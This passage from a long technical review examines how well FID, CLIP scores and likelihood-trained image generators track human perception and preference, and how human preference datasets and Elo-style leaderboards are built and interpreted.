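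Raters in the HYPE study and in Stein's judged realism. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) compared FID with human preference instead. The researchers ran three models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, at guidance strengths of 3, 6 and 9. For each of 100 COCO captions, human annotators ranked the nine resulting images. The researchers then calculated how often each of the nine settings beat the others according to people and according to FID. The correlation was −0.900, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In this experiment, people usually preferred the settings with worse FID.

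Kirstain and colleagues suggest that guidance explains the disagreement between metrics and human raters. Stronger guidance makes images more vivid, which people typically prefer, but less like the everyday photographs in COCO.

A simplified example shows how the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose that vividness has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among real photographs. For a single feature, FID reduces to

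$$(\mu_r-\mu_g)^2+(\sigma_r-\sigma_g)^2$$

FID measures how far a model's images depart from the data but not whether people prefer the change. Suppose it is calculated on vividness alone, which follows a bell curve in each set of images, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the photographs. A model that matches the photographs exactly scores 0. If strong guidance raises the mean to 1 and narrows the standard deviation to 0.5, the score worsens to $1+0.25=1.25$. But if viewers always choose the more vivid picture, they choose the guided model's picture over the exact match's 81% of the time. A model with the same standard deviation but a mean of −1 would also score 1.25, yet viewers would choose its picture only 19% of the time.

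This is compatible with the earlier results in which guidance greatly improved FID, because a little guidance removes bad samples, while more pulls the whole set away from the data. Stein and colleagues sampled the diffusion model DiT at guidance strengths of 1.5 and 4. At 4, its images fooled people more often but were less varied, and the DINOv2 distance was worse, even though DINOv2 features generally matched human judgments best.

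The −0.900 correlation is still an extreme figure from a small experiment, which covered only nine settings of three models. The annotators were the researchers' friends and colleagues. A test over a range of weaker guidance might well have given a positive correlation.

Podell, English and colleagues (2023), in *SDXL*, asked users to pick their favourite of four images. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) won 36.9% of the time, and a version with an extra refinement stage won 48.4%. The older Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 won 7.9% and 6.7%. Yet SDXL had a worse FID than both older models, and CLIP scores didn't reflect the improvement either.

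SDXL's main network was about three times as large as its predecessors', and its published training recipe includes no preference tuning. So FID can also miss a real improvement in a larger base model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, however, because Podell and colleagues also changed the text encoders, the autoencoder and how the model handles image dimensions.

CLIP scores are also a weak guide to human preference. Kirstain and colleagues compared several automatic scores with 14,000 choices by real users across 45 model settings. Ratings from an ordinary CLIP network had a correlation of only 0.313 with the users' ratings, while those from PickScore, a reward model they had trained on other users' choices, reached 0.790. CLIP had learned from captions which words fit a picture, but that fit accounted for little of what users wanted.

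### Scores better than real photographs

By 2026, FID scores on ImageNet had fallen so low that they were hard to interpret. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured the FID of 50,000 real validation photographs against the training set and got 1.68. Several recent generators score below 1.5, which, taken literally, would mean that their images are more realistic than real photographs.

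Yang and colleagues trained generators directly on FID to see how far it could fall. One model's FID fell from 3.31 to 0.81. They then measured the distance between the model's images and the training set in six feature spaces, dividing each result by the distance for real validation photographs, so that real photographs score 1. The model's average fell only from 13.70 to 10.81 with the extra training, so most of the improvement was specific to the Inception features that FID uses.

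A deliberate stress test optimized the model much harder for Inception-based scores. The model's FID improved to 2.09, but its images had unnatural colours and obvious defects. The six-feature average rose to 50.66.

Yang and colleagues also trained versions on newer features. When they used features from SigLIP, a network trained on images and text, the six-feature average fell to 5.85 but FID rose to 7.71. After looking at samples, they judged that this version's images had better object structure than those from the model with the lowest FID. Their formal human study, with 2,929 votes from 17 people, compared base models with versions trained on a mixture of features. People preferred the versions trained on the mixture, but these had improved on both FID and the six-feature average, so the study can't show which metric better matches human preference.

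The same study compared generators with real photographs. Raters favored the photographs over even the most popular generator, although the generator had a better (lower) FID, below 1 compared with 1.68 for the photographs.

Small gains in FID are therefore weak evidence of quality, and *FeaTok* (2026) reports that improvements at this level don't consistently agree with other measures of fidelity. FID's reliability also depends on the choice of real images. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) improved sample quality in a controlled way and measured FID against six reference sets. FID tended to track these improvements better when the reference images were similar to one another. On COCO, whose images are very varied, spending more computation on each sample made the images visibly sharper but worsened FID.

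*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) attributes apparent contradictions like these to researchers misreading a distance between two sets of images as a measure of each image's quality. This seems right for guidance, where FID correctly increases because the set has moved away from the data. It explains the Muse result less well, since randomly replacing parts of an image shouldn't bring a set closer to real photographs.

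Fréchet distances match human ratings better when people are judging how distorted an image is. *WaiT for the Signal* (2026) tested two of these distances on images with blur, noise and other distortions, using about 1.13 million human judgments. Across 116 groups of distorted images, the correlations with human ratings were 0.695 and 0.708. These correlations are strong but leave about half of the variation between groups unexplained. The images were distorted copies of the same originals, so raters did not judge whether new compositions were attractive.

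FID can also disagree with likelihood. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, trained several diffusion models on the same data and combined their predictions at every denoising step. This generally improved likelihood on CIFAR-10 and FFHQ but didn't consistently improve FID. Given FID's record with human raters, we can't conclude from these scores alone that the pictures were no better.

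### Can people still tell?

People now find it hard to recognise some generated images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) asked 165 people to sort real photographs from images made with Midjourney, a commercial generator. Participants were right 54% of the time and improved little with repeated attempts. The test used 120 images chosen to be difficult, so the result applies to good examples of Midjourney's output rather than the average.

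*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) similarly describes research in which people detected generated landscapes, buildings and interiors with moderate accuracy overall, but did substantially worse on images from more advanced models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people often do no better than chance at identifying deepfakes.

These results differ from those of the human study by Yang and colleagues, in which real photographs still won, partly because their voters saw grids of nine randomly chosen images. If one generated image in ten has a visible flaw, a grid of nine has a 61% chance of containing at least one. The generators were also different, and the voters chose the grid with higher fidelity instead of labelling each image as real or fake.

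Automatic judges may now be stricter than people. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) tested people on real portraits and AI-generated counterparts from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested 19 models that process both images and text on the same portraits. The best models detected fakes more accurately than young adults, but their confidence was a less reliable indicator of whether they were right.

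A judge like this could be useful for finding flaws, but it would underestimate how real the images look to people. We also can't infer from its skill at detection whether it shares people's taste. The human detection studies don't isolate the effect of likelihood training, because they tested finished commercial products, whose developers may well have used preference tuning.

### What a falling FID can show

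Scaling evidence is stronger when the improvement is large and little else changed. The FID of Google's Parti roughly halved between its smallest and largest versions. A drop that large within one model family is reasonable evidence of greater realism, though it was measured against COCO, where FID can be misleading. A drop from 2.0 to 1.5 between two unrelated systems would be much weaker evidence. Chickering and colleagues found that FID and KID improved steadily with model size, which shows that larger models match the data more closely in Inception's features.

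None of this evidence supports using a closer match to the data as a measure of human preference, because guidance alone can make the match worse while leading more raters to prefer the images.

The evidence that realism and preference differ is weaker, because none of these studies asked people to judge the same images on both. Stronger guidance made DiT's images look more real and Stable Diffusion's more popular, so realism and preference may often increase together. But they can't be the same thing, because people can like an image they would never mistake for a photograph, such as the portrait of a giant ninja teddy bear that one user of Kirstain and colleagues' website requested. Realism also has little room to improve once people are guessing which images are real, as Pavão's participants nearly were, but people can still like one convincing portrait much more than another.

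## What networks learn about human perception without preference labels

The evidence so far concerns the pictures that models produce, but a network may also contain information about human perception that doesn't show up in its ordinary samples. Researchers can look for it by giving the network existing pictures and comparing its responses with people's. If likelihood training already supplies most of this information, later tuning only has to make the model use it.

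Much of this research used networks trained for something other than image likelihood. Classification networks such as Inception learn to predict labels, and contrastive networks such as CLIP learn to match pictures with captions. Neither kind needs to assign a probability to a picture, so their results can't be credited to likelihood training.

### Using an image generator as a classifier

A text-to-image model can recognise objects as well as draw them. To decide whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, a researcher adds noise to it and has the model remove the noise twice, once with a caption that mentions a cat and once with a caption that mentions a dog. The caption that gives the smaller error wins. With many captions, and errors averaged over many noise levels, the choice is

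$$\hat y=\arg\min_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,t}\left[w_t\,\lVert x-\tilde x_\theta(x_t,y,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $x_t$ is its noisy copy, $\tilde x_\theta$ is the model's reconstruction given caption $y$, and $w_t$ is a weight for each noise level. The weighted error stands in for the negative log-likelihood of the picture given the caption. By Bayes' rule, if all the categories are equally common, the caption that makes the picture most likely is the most probable caption given the picture. A picture's raw likelihood depends heavily on how plain it is, but this effect largely cancels out when comparing captions for the same picture.

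*Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) tested Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti on 17 sets of sketches, silhouettes and distorted photographs that 90 people had classified in a laboratory. One set contains pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. A model's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, among answers that match either the shape or the texture.

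The comparison also covers error consistency, which measures whether a model and a person make mistakes on the same pictures:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often that would happen by chance. If each is right on 90% of pictures, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 82%. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

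| Model | Training | Shape bias | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen | Likelihood (diffusion) | 99% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | Likelihood (diffusion) | 93% | 0.26 |
| Parti | Likelihood (autoregressive) | 92% | 0.23 |
| CLIP, one prompt per category | Contrastive | 80% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 prompts per category | Contrastive | 57% | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | Classification | 87% | 0.26 |
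| ResNet-50 | Classification | 21% | 0.21 |

People average 96% on shape bias, so all three generators come close. Their errors are weaker evidence for likelihood training, because only Imagen beats ViT-22B, the best of the other networks. Stable Diffusion ties with it, and Parti does worse.

Jaini and colleagues also used four ambiguous pictures, including a drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. When they prompted the generators for each animal, the reconstructions had a duck facing left and a rabbit facing right, as people see them. Because the prompts named the animals, the result is informative only in that the models put each one in the right place and pose. Four hand-picked examples can't show how often this would happen.

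### Blur as an alternative explanation

Imagen's base model works at 64 by 64 pixels, so Jaini and colleagues had to shrink every picture before testing it. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that this shrinking, which removes fine texture, explains Imagen's resemblance to people better than its training does. When they blurred the test pictures for OpenCLIP, a large contrastive network, without retraining it, its shape bias rose from 60% to 96%. Its error consistency rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.31 for Imagen and an average of 0.43 between two people.

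They also searched for the filter that would bring the network's errors closest to people's, and that filter again removed mainly fine detail. They attribute this to people seeing each test picture for only a fifth of a second, too short for the visual system to pick up much fine detail. The benchmark therefore compares models with people who glimpsed each picture briefly, rather than with people who can study two pictures and choose one.

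This accounts well for Imagen's errors, but not for all of the generators' shape bias, since Stable Diffusion received the pictures at 512 pixels and Parti at 256. Jaini and colleagues suggested that diffusion noise makes a network rely on coarse structure, and they raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 21% to 78% by adding such noise during training and testing. Its error consistency fell from 0.21 to 0.18, so a human-like shape bias doesn't guarantee human-like mistakes. But Parti's shape bias was 92% even though it never trains on diffusion noise. Something else about generative training, or about the captions and data, probably contributes.

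In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested how well generators used as classifiers match attributes to the right objects and how much they depend on size, order and background. The generators' biases differed from those of other networks that process images and text.

### Which pictures look alike

A more direct test is to check whether pictures that people find similar also have similar internal features in a network. In the odd-one-out task, people see pictures of three different objects and pick the one least like the others. For a network, researchers record its internal features for each picture, find the two pictures with the most similar features and treat the third as the odd one out.

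*An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (Linhardt, Morik and colleagues, 2024) tested three versions of Stable Diffusion against 4.7 million human choices among pictures of 1,854 objects. The best layer of each version matched the human choice 43% to 45% of the time. Guessing would match 33% of the time, and because people disagree with one another, no model could exceed about 67%. The features therefore got only about a third of the way from guessing to the maximum. Networks trained only on ImageNet, which has far less data than Stable Diffusion was trained on, do about as well.

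The features could contain the information but arrange it differently. Linhardt and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear transformation of the features to some of the human choices and checking it on others. Agreement rose substantially, but it ended only slightly above that of models trained on much less data and below that of contrastive networks trained on large collections of images and text.

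Larger networks don't reliably match human perception better either. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that larger ImageNet models classified pictures more accurately but didn't consistently agree more with people on the odd one out. Most of the networks were trained for recognition, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from scaling likelihood training.

Likelihood-trained networks do much better when the question is how different two versions of the same picture look. In *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data*, Ohayon, Fiquet and colleagues (2025) trained a denoiser on ImageNet photographs, with no human ratings, and used it to calculate a distance. They add the same noise to both pictures, let the denoiser estimate each original, and compare the two errors:

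$$d(x_1,x_2)^2=\int_0^{\Gamma}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e_1(\gamma)-e_2(\gamma)\rVert^2\,d\gamma$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the original pictures minus the denoiser's estimates of them, $\gamma$ is the signal-to-noise ratio, and $\Gamma$ is the highest ratio included. Two pictures can be equally probable and look nothing alike, so subtracting their log-probabilities wouldn't measure how different they look.

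If the data follow a Gaussian distribution and $\Gamma$ is infinite, the formula divides each change by how much the data normally vary in that direction. A change of 10 units counts as 2 where the standard deviation is 5 and as 0.2 where it is 50. Photographs vary a lot in overall brightness but rarely contain random speckle, so speckle adds more to the distance than a brightness shift with the same pixel error, and people also tend to notice speckle more.

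On three standard collections of distorted photographs, this distance predicted human ratings about as well as the best measures trained on such ratings. It did poorly on a collection that tests whether textures look alike. Another version of the formula worked well on textures but failed on the photographs. Ohayon and colleagues have no general rule for choosing the version or $\Gamma$, so choosing them for each task may still require human ratings.

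The order in which a diffusion model forms a picture also contains information about human perception. *FoMo* (2026) added noise to a picture at five stages of the denoising process and regenerated it from each. Versions regenerated from later stages kept more of the original, and people generally judged them more similar to it.

A good perceptual distance can also come from a model that doesn't generate images. Without using human judgments, *JLD* (2026) derives one from a vision encoder, a network that turns pictures into features, by measuring how much small changes in a picture affect the encoder's output. When two distorted photographs had the same pixel error, the distance matched people's preference 79.9% of the time.

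### Too much detail or too little

Classification training can eventually make a network's similarity scores match human judgments less closely. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and Kalchbrenner (2022) found that agreement with human judgments rose with ImageNet accuracy up to a point, then fell. Some networks trained for fewer than five passes through the data matched the best networks trained directly on human judgments.

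A likely reason is that recognition networks learn to ignore blur and other changes that people notice. Likelihood training rewards models for predicting detail that people can't see, which is nearly the opposite problem. Combining the recognition and likelihood objectives might therefore match human perception better than using either alone.

Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, tested such mixtures. They used a kind of network whose outputs can serve both as a classifier and as a probability model of pictures, and trained 11 copies that differed only in the balance between the two goals:

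$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,c\,\log p_\theta(x)+(1-\alpha)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Training maximises this quantity, averaged over the training data. The first term is the picture's log-likelihood, which the team could only approximate, and the second is the log-probability of the correct label. The factor $c$ keeps the two terms on a comparable scale. Setting $\alpha=0$ gives an ordinary classifier, and $\alpha=1$ gives likelihood training alone.

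A mixture network agreed best with people on all six tests. The best $\alpha$ ranged from 0.3, for relying on the same parts of a picture as people, to 0.8, for being uncertain about the same ambiguous pictures. It was 0.5 for how glossy a surface looks and about 0.6 for the similarity of distorted image patches.

Four of these tests require the network to name objects, which a network trained only on $p_\theta(x)$ never learns to do, so its failure on them isn't surprising. The similarity and gloss tests are fairer to likelihood training. Yet even on gloss, the pure classifier beat the pure likelihood model, reversing an earlier result from a comparison of networks with different designs. These networks are much smaller than modern generators, though, and a different way of approximating the likelihood might change the results.

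### Loss as a measure of naturalness

The studies above test recognition and similarity, but a closer test of realism is whether a generator's training loss rises when a picture looks wrong to people. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested this with 25 image and video generators, including Stable Diffusion, FLUX and Qwen-Image.

The loss on a single picture barely predicted how unnatural people rated it. For the typical model, the correlation between the two was between −0.20 and 0.24, depending on the test. Removing a shadow could lower the loss while making the scene physically impossible, presumably for the same reason that blurring a photograph raises its likelihood.

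Fukiage therefore made pairs of pictures with nearly the same content. In 140 photographs of faces, he flipped the eyes and mouth upside down in place. This looks grotesque in an upright face but is hard to notice when the whole face is upside down. He also rendered 288 pairs of scenes in which one version had mismatched shadows, reflections or lighting. People rated every picture's naturalness from 1 to 5, and he compared the drop in rating with the rise in loss:

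$$h=R(x_{\text{original}})-R(x_{\text{changed}}),\qquad u=L(x_{\text{changed}})-L(x_{\text{original}})$$

Here $R$ is the average human rating and $L$ is the model's loss. The median correlation between $h$ and $u$ was 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for scenes, and the best models reached 0.84 and 0.64. Much of the agreement on faces comes from the difference between upright and upside-down faces. When Fukiage compared pictures only within each condition, the medians fell to 0.41 and 0.27, but the correlation stayed positive for every model on both tasks.

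Some of the best evidence that likelihood training teaches a network about human perception comes from models that agreed well with people without explicit preference tuning. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, scored 0.83 on faces. The clearest case is JiT, a family of models that work directly on pixels and were trained only on ImageNet, so neither an autoencoder shaped by human similarity judgments nor an aesthetic filter on web images can explain their result. Their agreement with people on faces rose with model size, reaching 0.58 for the best of them.

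Increasing model size did not always improve agreement with people. Larger models were more sensitive to mismatched reflections but agreed no better with people about which ones looked unnatural. People also objected strongly to reflections with slightly wrong colours, but these errors hardly changed the models' losses.

The noise level at which a model agreed best with people was higher than the level at which it was most sensitive to the changes. This was true of all 25 models for the scenes and of 20 for faces. At low noise, the loss responds strongly to fine detail that matters less to people. This gives some support to developers who concentrate training on intermediate noise.

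For 11 of the image models, Fukiage compared agreement with people to Elo scores from public votes. Models that agreed more with people on the scenes tended to have higher Elo scores, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but on faces the correlation was only 0.19. With so few models, which differ in size, data and later tuning, this comparison can't show that closer agreement with people about naturalness made people prefer a model's pictures.

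### Predicting beauty from a network's features

Taste needs a separate test, and the usual one is a linear read-out. A researcher records a network's features $\phi(x)$ for pictures that people have rated, leaves the network unchanged, and fits one weight to each feature:

$$\hat r(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)+b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to bring the predicted rating $\hat r$ close to the real one, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. The formula is then tested on pictures left out of the fitting. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) applies this method, layer by layer, to networks that had never trained on aesthetic ratings. It uses 900 photographs, each with a beauty score averaged over at least 100 people.

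How well a network's features predict people's ratings of pictures depends heavily on the pictures. *Predicting beauty, liking, and aesthetic quality* (2023) compares 12 collections of artworks and photographs, and reports that the features of an object-recognition network predicted ratings much better in some collections than in others. That network was trained to classify images, so this result is only limited evidence about what likelihood training teaches.

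In *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, López and Triesch (2026) trained 12 variational autoencoders on four collections of face photographs without any attractiveness ratings. These networks learn by raising the ELBO, a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data. López and Triesch measured the ELBO of 597 other faces that people had rated for attractiveness. Faces rated more attractive tended to have a higher ELBO, with average correlations of 0.25 to 0.31 across the four training collections. The correlation was positive for every model in all eight ethnicity and gender groups.

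This result supports the theory that people like what is easy to process. It goes further than the earlier work, which used 60 measurements of each face, because these networks learned from pixels. But López and Triesch had aligned the faces and replaced everything around them with grey, which removed much of the irrelevant variation that dominates the likelihood of ordinary photographs. The ELBO accounts for only 6% to 10% of the variation in ratings, and some of that may reflect smooth skin being easier to compress.

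A linear read-out from the same networks did much better, predicting the attractiveness of faces left out of the fitting with a correlation of about 0.53, or 28% of the variation. When López and Triesch applied a read-out fitted to one network to another network trained on a different collection of faces, the correlation was still 0.52 on average. So likelihood training had produced features that carry information about attractiveness, most of which the ELBO doesn't capture.

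A successful read-out doesn't mean that the model tends to generate attractive faces. This type of autoencoder generates a face by drawing 128 numbers at random from bell curves centred on zero and decoding them. Along any direction, including the one that predicts attractiveness, a draw is equally likely to fall on either side of zero, so the model doesn't favour the attractive side. Someone would have to shift the numbers toward that side, and would need human ratings to know which side it is.

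A good model of photographs has to represent what makes them ugly as well as what makes them beautiful, because it must predict both kinds. It may have features for harsh flash, motion blur and evening light, since each helps it remove noise. A read-out trained on human ratings then learns which of these qualities people like. In effect, the read-out is a small reward model built on existing features, which may help explain why preference tuning can work with relatively few training steps.

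Read-outs are also a poor way to compare training methods. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compares networks before and after fitting linear transformations of their features to the same odd-one-out choices. Before fitting, the networks differed considerably in which objects they represented as similar, with correlations between them typically from 0.2 to 0.5. After fitting, they were much more alike. A good fit to human ratings may therefore result as much from the fitting as from the original training, and two networks with similar scores may have learned quite different things.

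## What records of human preference measure

The quality of human ratings limits any read-out fitted to them. Researchers have collected millions of choices between images, and these choices can help show whether people would be satisfied with a perfect copy of the training data. But for each collection, researchers asked different people a different question, and people often disagree.

### How researchers collect choices

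On the Pick-a-Pic website, a user types a prompt, sees two images and clicks the better one or declares a tie. The site then replaces the rejected image with a new one and the user chooses again. Kirstain and colleagues also tried showing four images at once, and two images without a tie option. The two-image format with ties kept users more engaged than these alternatives and led to better agreement between raters.

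One ranking of four images implies a winner in each of six pairs, so ranking produces more comparisons for less work. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Human Preference Score v2* to build most of the second Human Preference Dataset (HPD v2). Its 645,090 training comparisons come from 107,515 rankings, each made by one person. Six comparisons from one ranking are weaker evidence than six separate votes, so the number of comparisons in such a dataset overstates how much information people gave about their preferences.

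The third version, HPD v3, adds newer generators and better photographs. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, had 9 to 19 people judge each pair they sent to annotators. They also collected choices that Midjourney users had made among their own images.

The largest collection comes from Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt and vote between images from two models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used about 5 million of these votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026, after removing careless voters and poor prompts.

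| Dataset | Size | Image sources | Raters | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic, first version | 583,747 training comparisons | Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 4,375 website users, judging their own prompts | Click the image you personally prefer, or declare a tie |
| ImageRewardDB | 137,000 comparisons | Stable Diffusion | Hired annotators | Rate match with the text, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank |
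| HPD v2 | 798,090 comparisons | 9 generators and COCO photographs | 57 contractors | Rank by image quality and match with the text, with quality usually first |
| HPD v3 | 1.17 million comparisons | 16 generators and 57,759 selected photographs | Screened annotators and Midjourney users | Weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities together |
| Arena | About 5 million votes | More than 100 generators | Public visitors | Pick the better of two images |

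The instructions given to raters can decide which image ranks higher. Wu and colleagues' guidelines put image quality ahead of match with the text, so for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head" they favour a well-formed cat with elf ears over a blurry, badly structured alternative. A reward model trained on these rankings therefore learns both the researchers' rule and the raters' own taste.

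The choice of prompts also affects what these records measure. Wu and colleagues report that 4.7% of the distinct prompts in Pick-a-Pic appear more than 50 times each, and that these prompts account for 34.9% of the examples. Kirstain and colleagues reduced the effect of this repetition on their reward model, PickScore, by giving less weight to examples whose prompts appeared more often.

### Turning votes into scores

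Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every image $x_i$ a score $r_i$ and assumes that the difference between two scores determines the chance that people choose one image over the other:

$$P(x_i \text{ beats } x_j)=\frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. To train a reward model, researchers give it the prompt and both images and adjust its weights to reduce $-\log P$ for the image people chose. This is also maximum likelihood training, but the data are people's choices, so the model learns which images people prefer rather than which images are common.

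Leaderboards use the same formula on the Elo scale, with one rating for each generator:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Ban and colleagues report an Arena rating of 1,132.8 for the image model FLUX.2-dev and 1,202 for a version they trained further. The gap is about 69 points, so the newer version's expected win rate is $1/(1+10^{-69/400})$, or about 60%. The ratings have margins of error of 14 and 13 points. If these are independent 95% margins, the gap is plausibly between 50 and 88 points, for a win rate of 57% to 62%. A gap of 100 points would mean a win rate of 64%, and 400 points would mean 91%.

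A single score doesn't show why the votes were split. A 60% win rate could mean that everyone slightly prefers the newer model, or that 60% of voters always prefer it and 40% never do. Both cases produce the same Elo gap, but in the second, a developer could please more people by offering both models.

The formula also makes strong assumptions about comparisons nobody has made. If model A beats B by two votes to one, and B beats C by the same margin, the formula implies that A beats C by four to one. Real choices needn't follow this rule, especially if voters compare A and B on beauty but B and C on whether the images contain the objects in the prompt.

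Ma and colleagues relaxed the model slightly by giving each image a bell curve of possible scores instead of one number. This raised their reward model's accuracy from 70.6% to 72.8% on Pick-a-Pic, but only from 76.3% to 76.9% on their own data. The bell curve represents uncertainty about an image's score but doesn't show which people would like it.

### Agreement limits accuracy

If people disagree about two images, no single answer can match them all. Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers the more popular image in a pair. The chance that two randomly chosen raters agree is

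$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

If a share $p$ of raters prefer the more popular image in a pair, a perfect predictor of the popular choice will match a random rater with probability $p$. In HPD v2, two raters agreed 78.1% of the time, which would give $p=87.5\%$ if every pair had the same split. The split varies, so 87.5% is an upper limit on the predictor's average accuracy. Wu and colleagues found that one rater matched the group's average ranking 85.0% of the time, and their reward model, HPS v2, reached 83.3% accuracy. Much of the model's remaining error may therefore come from disagreement between people rather than a failure to learn what most of them like.

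Agreement also depends on how different the models are. Raters agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker model, but only 62.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with CogView2. As the best generators become more alike in quality, votes between them should become harder to predict.

Ma and colleagues report 76.5% agreement for HPD v3 and 59.9% for HPD v2. Wu and colleagues report 78.1% for HPD v2, so the two groups must measure agreement differently. How annotators were selected may partly explain the increase from v2 to v3. To qualify, they had to match professional artists' answers on at least 16 of 20 image pairs, so someone with consistent but unusual taste could fail. The reward model HPSv3 was then trained only on annotated pairs with a confidence score of at least 95%. This filter removes careless answers, but also many pairs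 on which people's tastes differ.

The same team measured how often several reward models predicted the preferred image in four test sets:

| Model | ImageRewardDB | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPD v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, without preference training | 57.1% | 60.8% | 65.1% | 48.6% |
| ImageReward | 65.1% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 58.6% |
| PickScore | 61.6% | 70.5% | 79.8% | 65.6% |
| HPS v2 | 65.7% | 63.8% | 83.3% | 65.3% |
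| HPSv3 | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

CLIP does no better than a coin toss on HPD v3. HPSv3 does best throughout, but it trained on samples from all four datasets.

On Pick-a-Pic, PickScore scored 70.5% at predicting users' choices, while human experts scored 68.0%. The experts were judging strangers' prompts and didn't know what the users had in mind. (Chance is 56.8% on this test because a guess of "tie" always earns at least half a point.) To find out how close PickScore came to the best possible score, researchers would have to show users the same pairs again and see how often they repeated their choices.

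These accuracies fall on unfamiliar material. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on a newer benchmark, MMRB2, and the models predicted the preferred image only 53.0% to 59.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model that processes images and text, reached 70.8% when asked to compare the two images directly. A high score on one preference dataset may therefore mean that a reward model has learned patterns specific to that dataset's raters and image generators, rather than human preference in general.

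### Do real photographs win?

If people consistently choose certain generated pictures over real ones, or certain real pictures over others, they would prefer a model that departed from the data distribution to one that matched it exactly.

HPD v2 includes comparisons between generated images and real COCO photographs. Wu and colleagues report how often raters agreed on these comparisons, but not which side won. Raters agreed 65.8% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the photographs, which is only possible if each side won at least about a fifth of the votes. So people chose a generated image over a real photograph fairly often, even in 2023, although the photographs may still have won overall.

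This isn't enough to show that a perfect copy would disappoint people, because a perfect copy should win half the time. The result also depends on which photographs are used. COCO consists mostly of everyday snapshots, while for HPD v3 Ma and colleagues kept only the tenth of the photographs in each category that an automatic aesthetic model scored highest. If those photographs beat a generator, the result would partly reflect that selection. A fair test of likelihood training would use random pictures from the generator's own training set.

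Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, came closer to this test. In their study, 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. Each set contained two real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits, and two faces generated by a diffusion model trained on that collection. The instructions described all four as AI-generated. After ranking them, participants rated how attractive, trustworthy and familiar each face seemed.

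The comparison between the two real photographs is especially useful because neither can contain a generator's mistakes. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, both when the instructions asked about "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006) and when they asked about "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018). The effect was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028). So people like some pictures in the collection more than others, and a model that copied the collection's proportions exactly would not produce what they like best.

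Mannering and colleagues then simulated a leaderboard from the participants' choices. They took the less attractive real face and the more attractive generated face from each set, and repeated the calculation with the selection reversed:

| Comparison | Average attractiveness, real | Average attractiveness, generated | Elo, real | Elo, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less attractive real, more attractive generated | 34.1 | 67.9 | 1,438.1 | 1,561.9 |
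| More attractive real, less attractive generated | 63.5 | 53.7 | 1,505.8 | 1,494.2 |

The generated faces' 124-point lead in the first row corresponds to a win rate of about 67%. The real faces' 12-point lead in the second row corresponds to only 52%. The attractiveness gap was also much smaller in the second row, so the two comparisons aren't equal and opposite.

The generated faces also seem to have been more attractive overall, averaging about 61 across the two rows, compared with 49 for the real ones. This is surprising, since a perfect fit should produce faces as attractive as the originals on average. Perhaps the generator smoothed away blemishes or favoured typical faces, but the sample is too small to tell. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the images, so ranking a face highly may also have led them to rate it higher.

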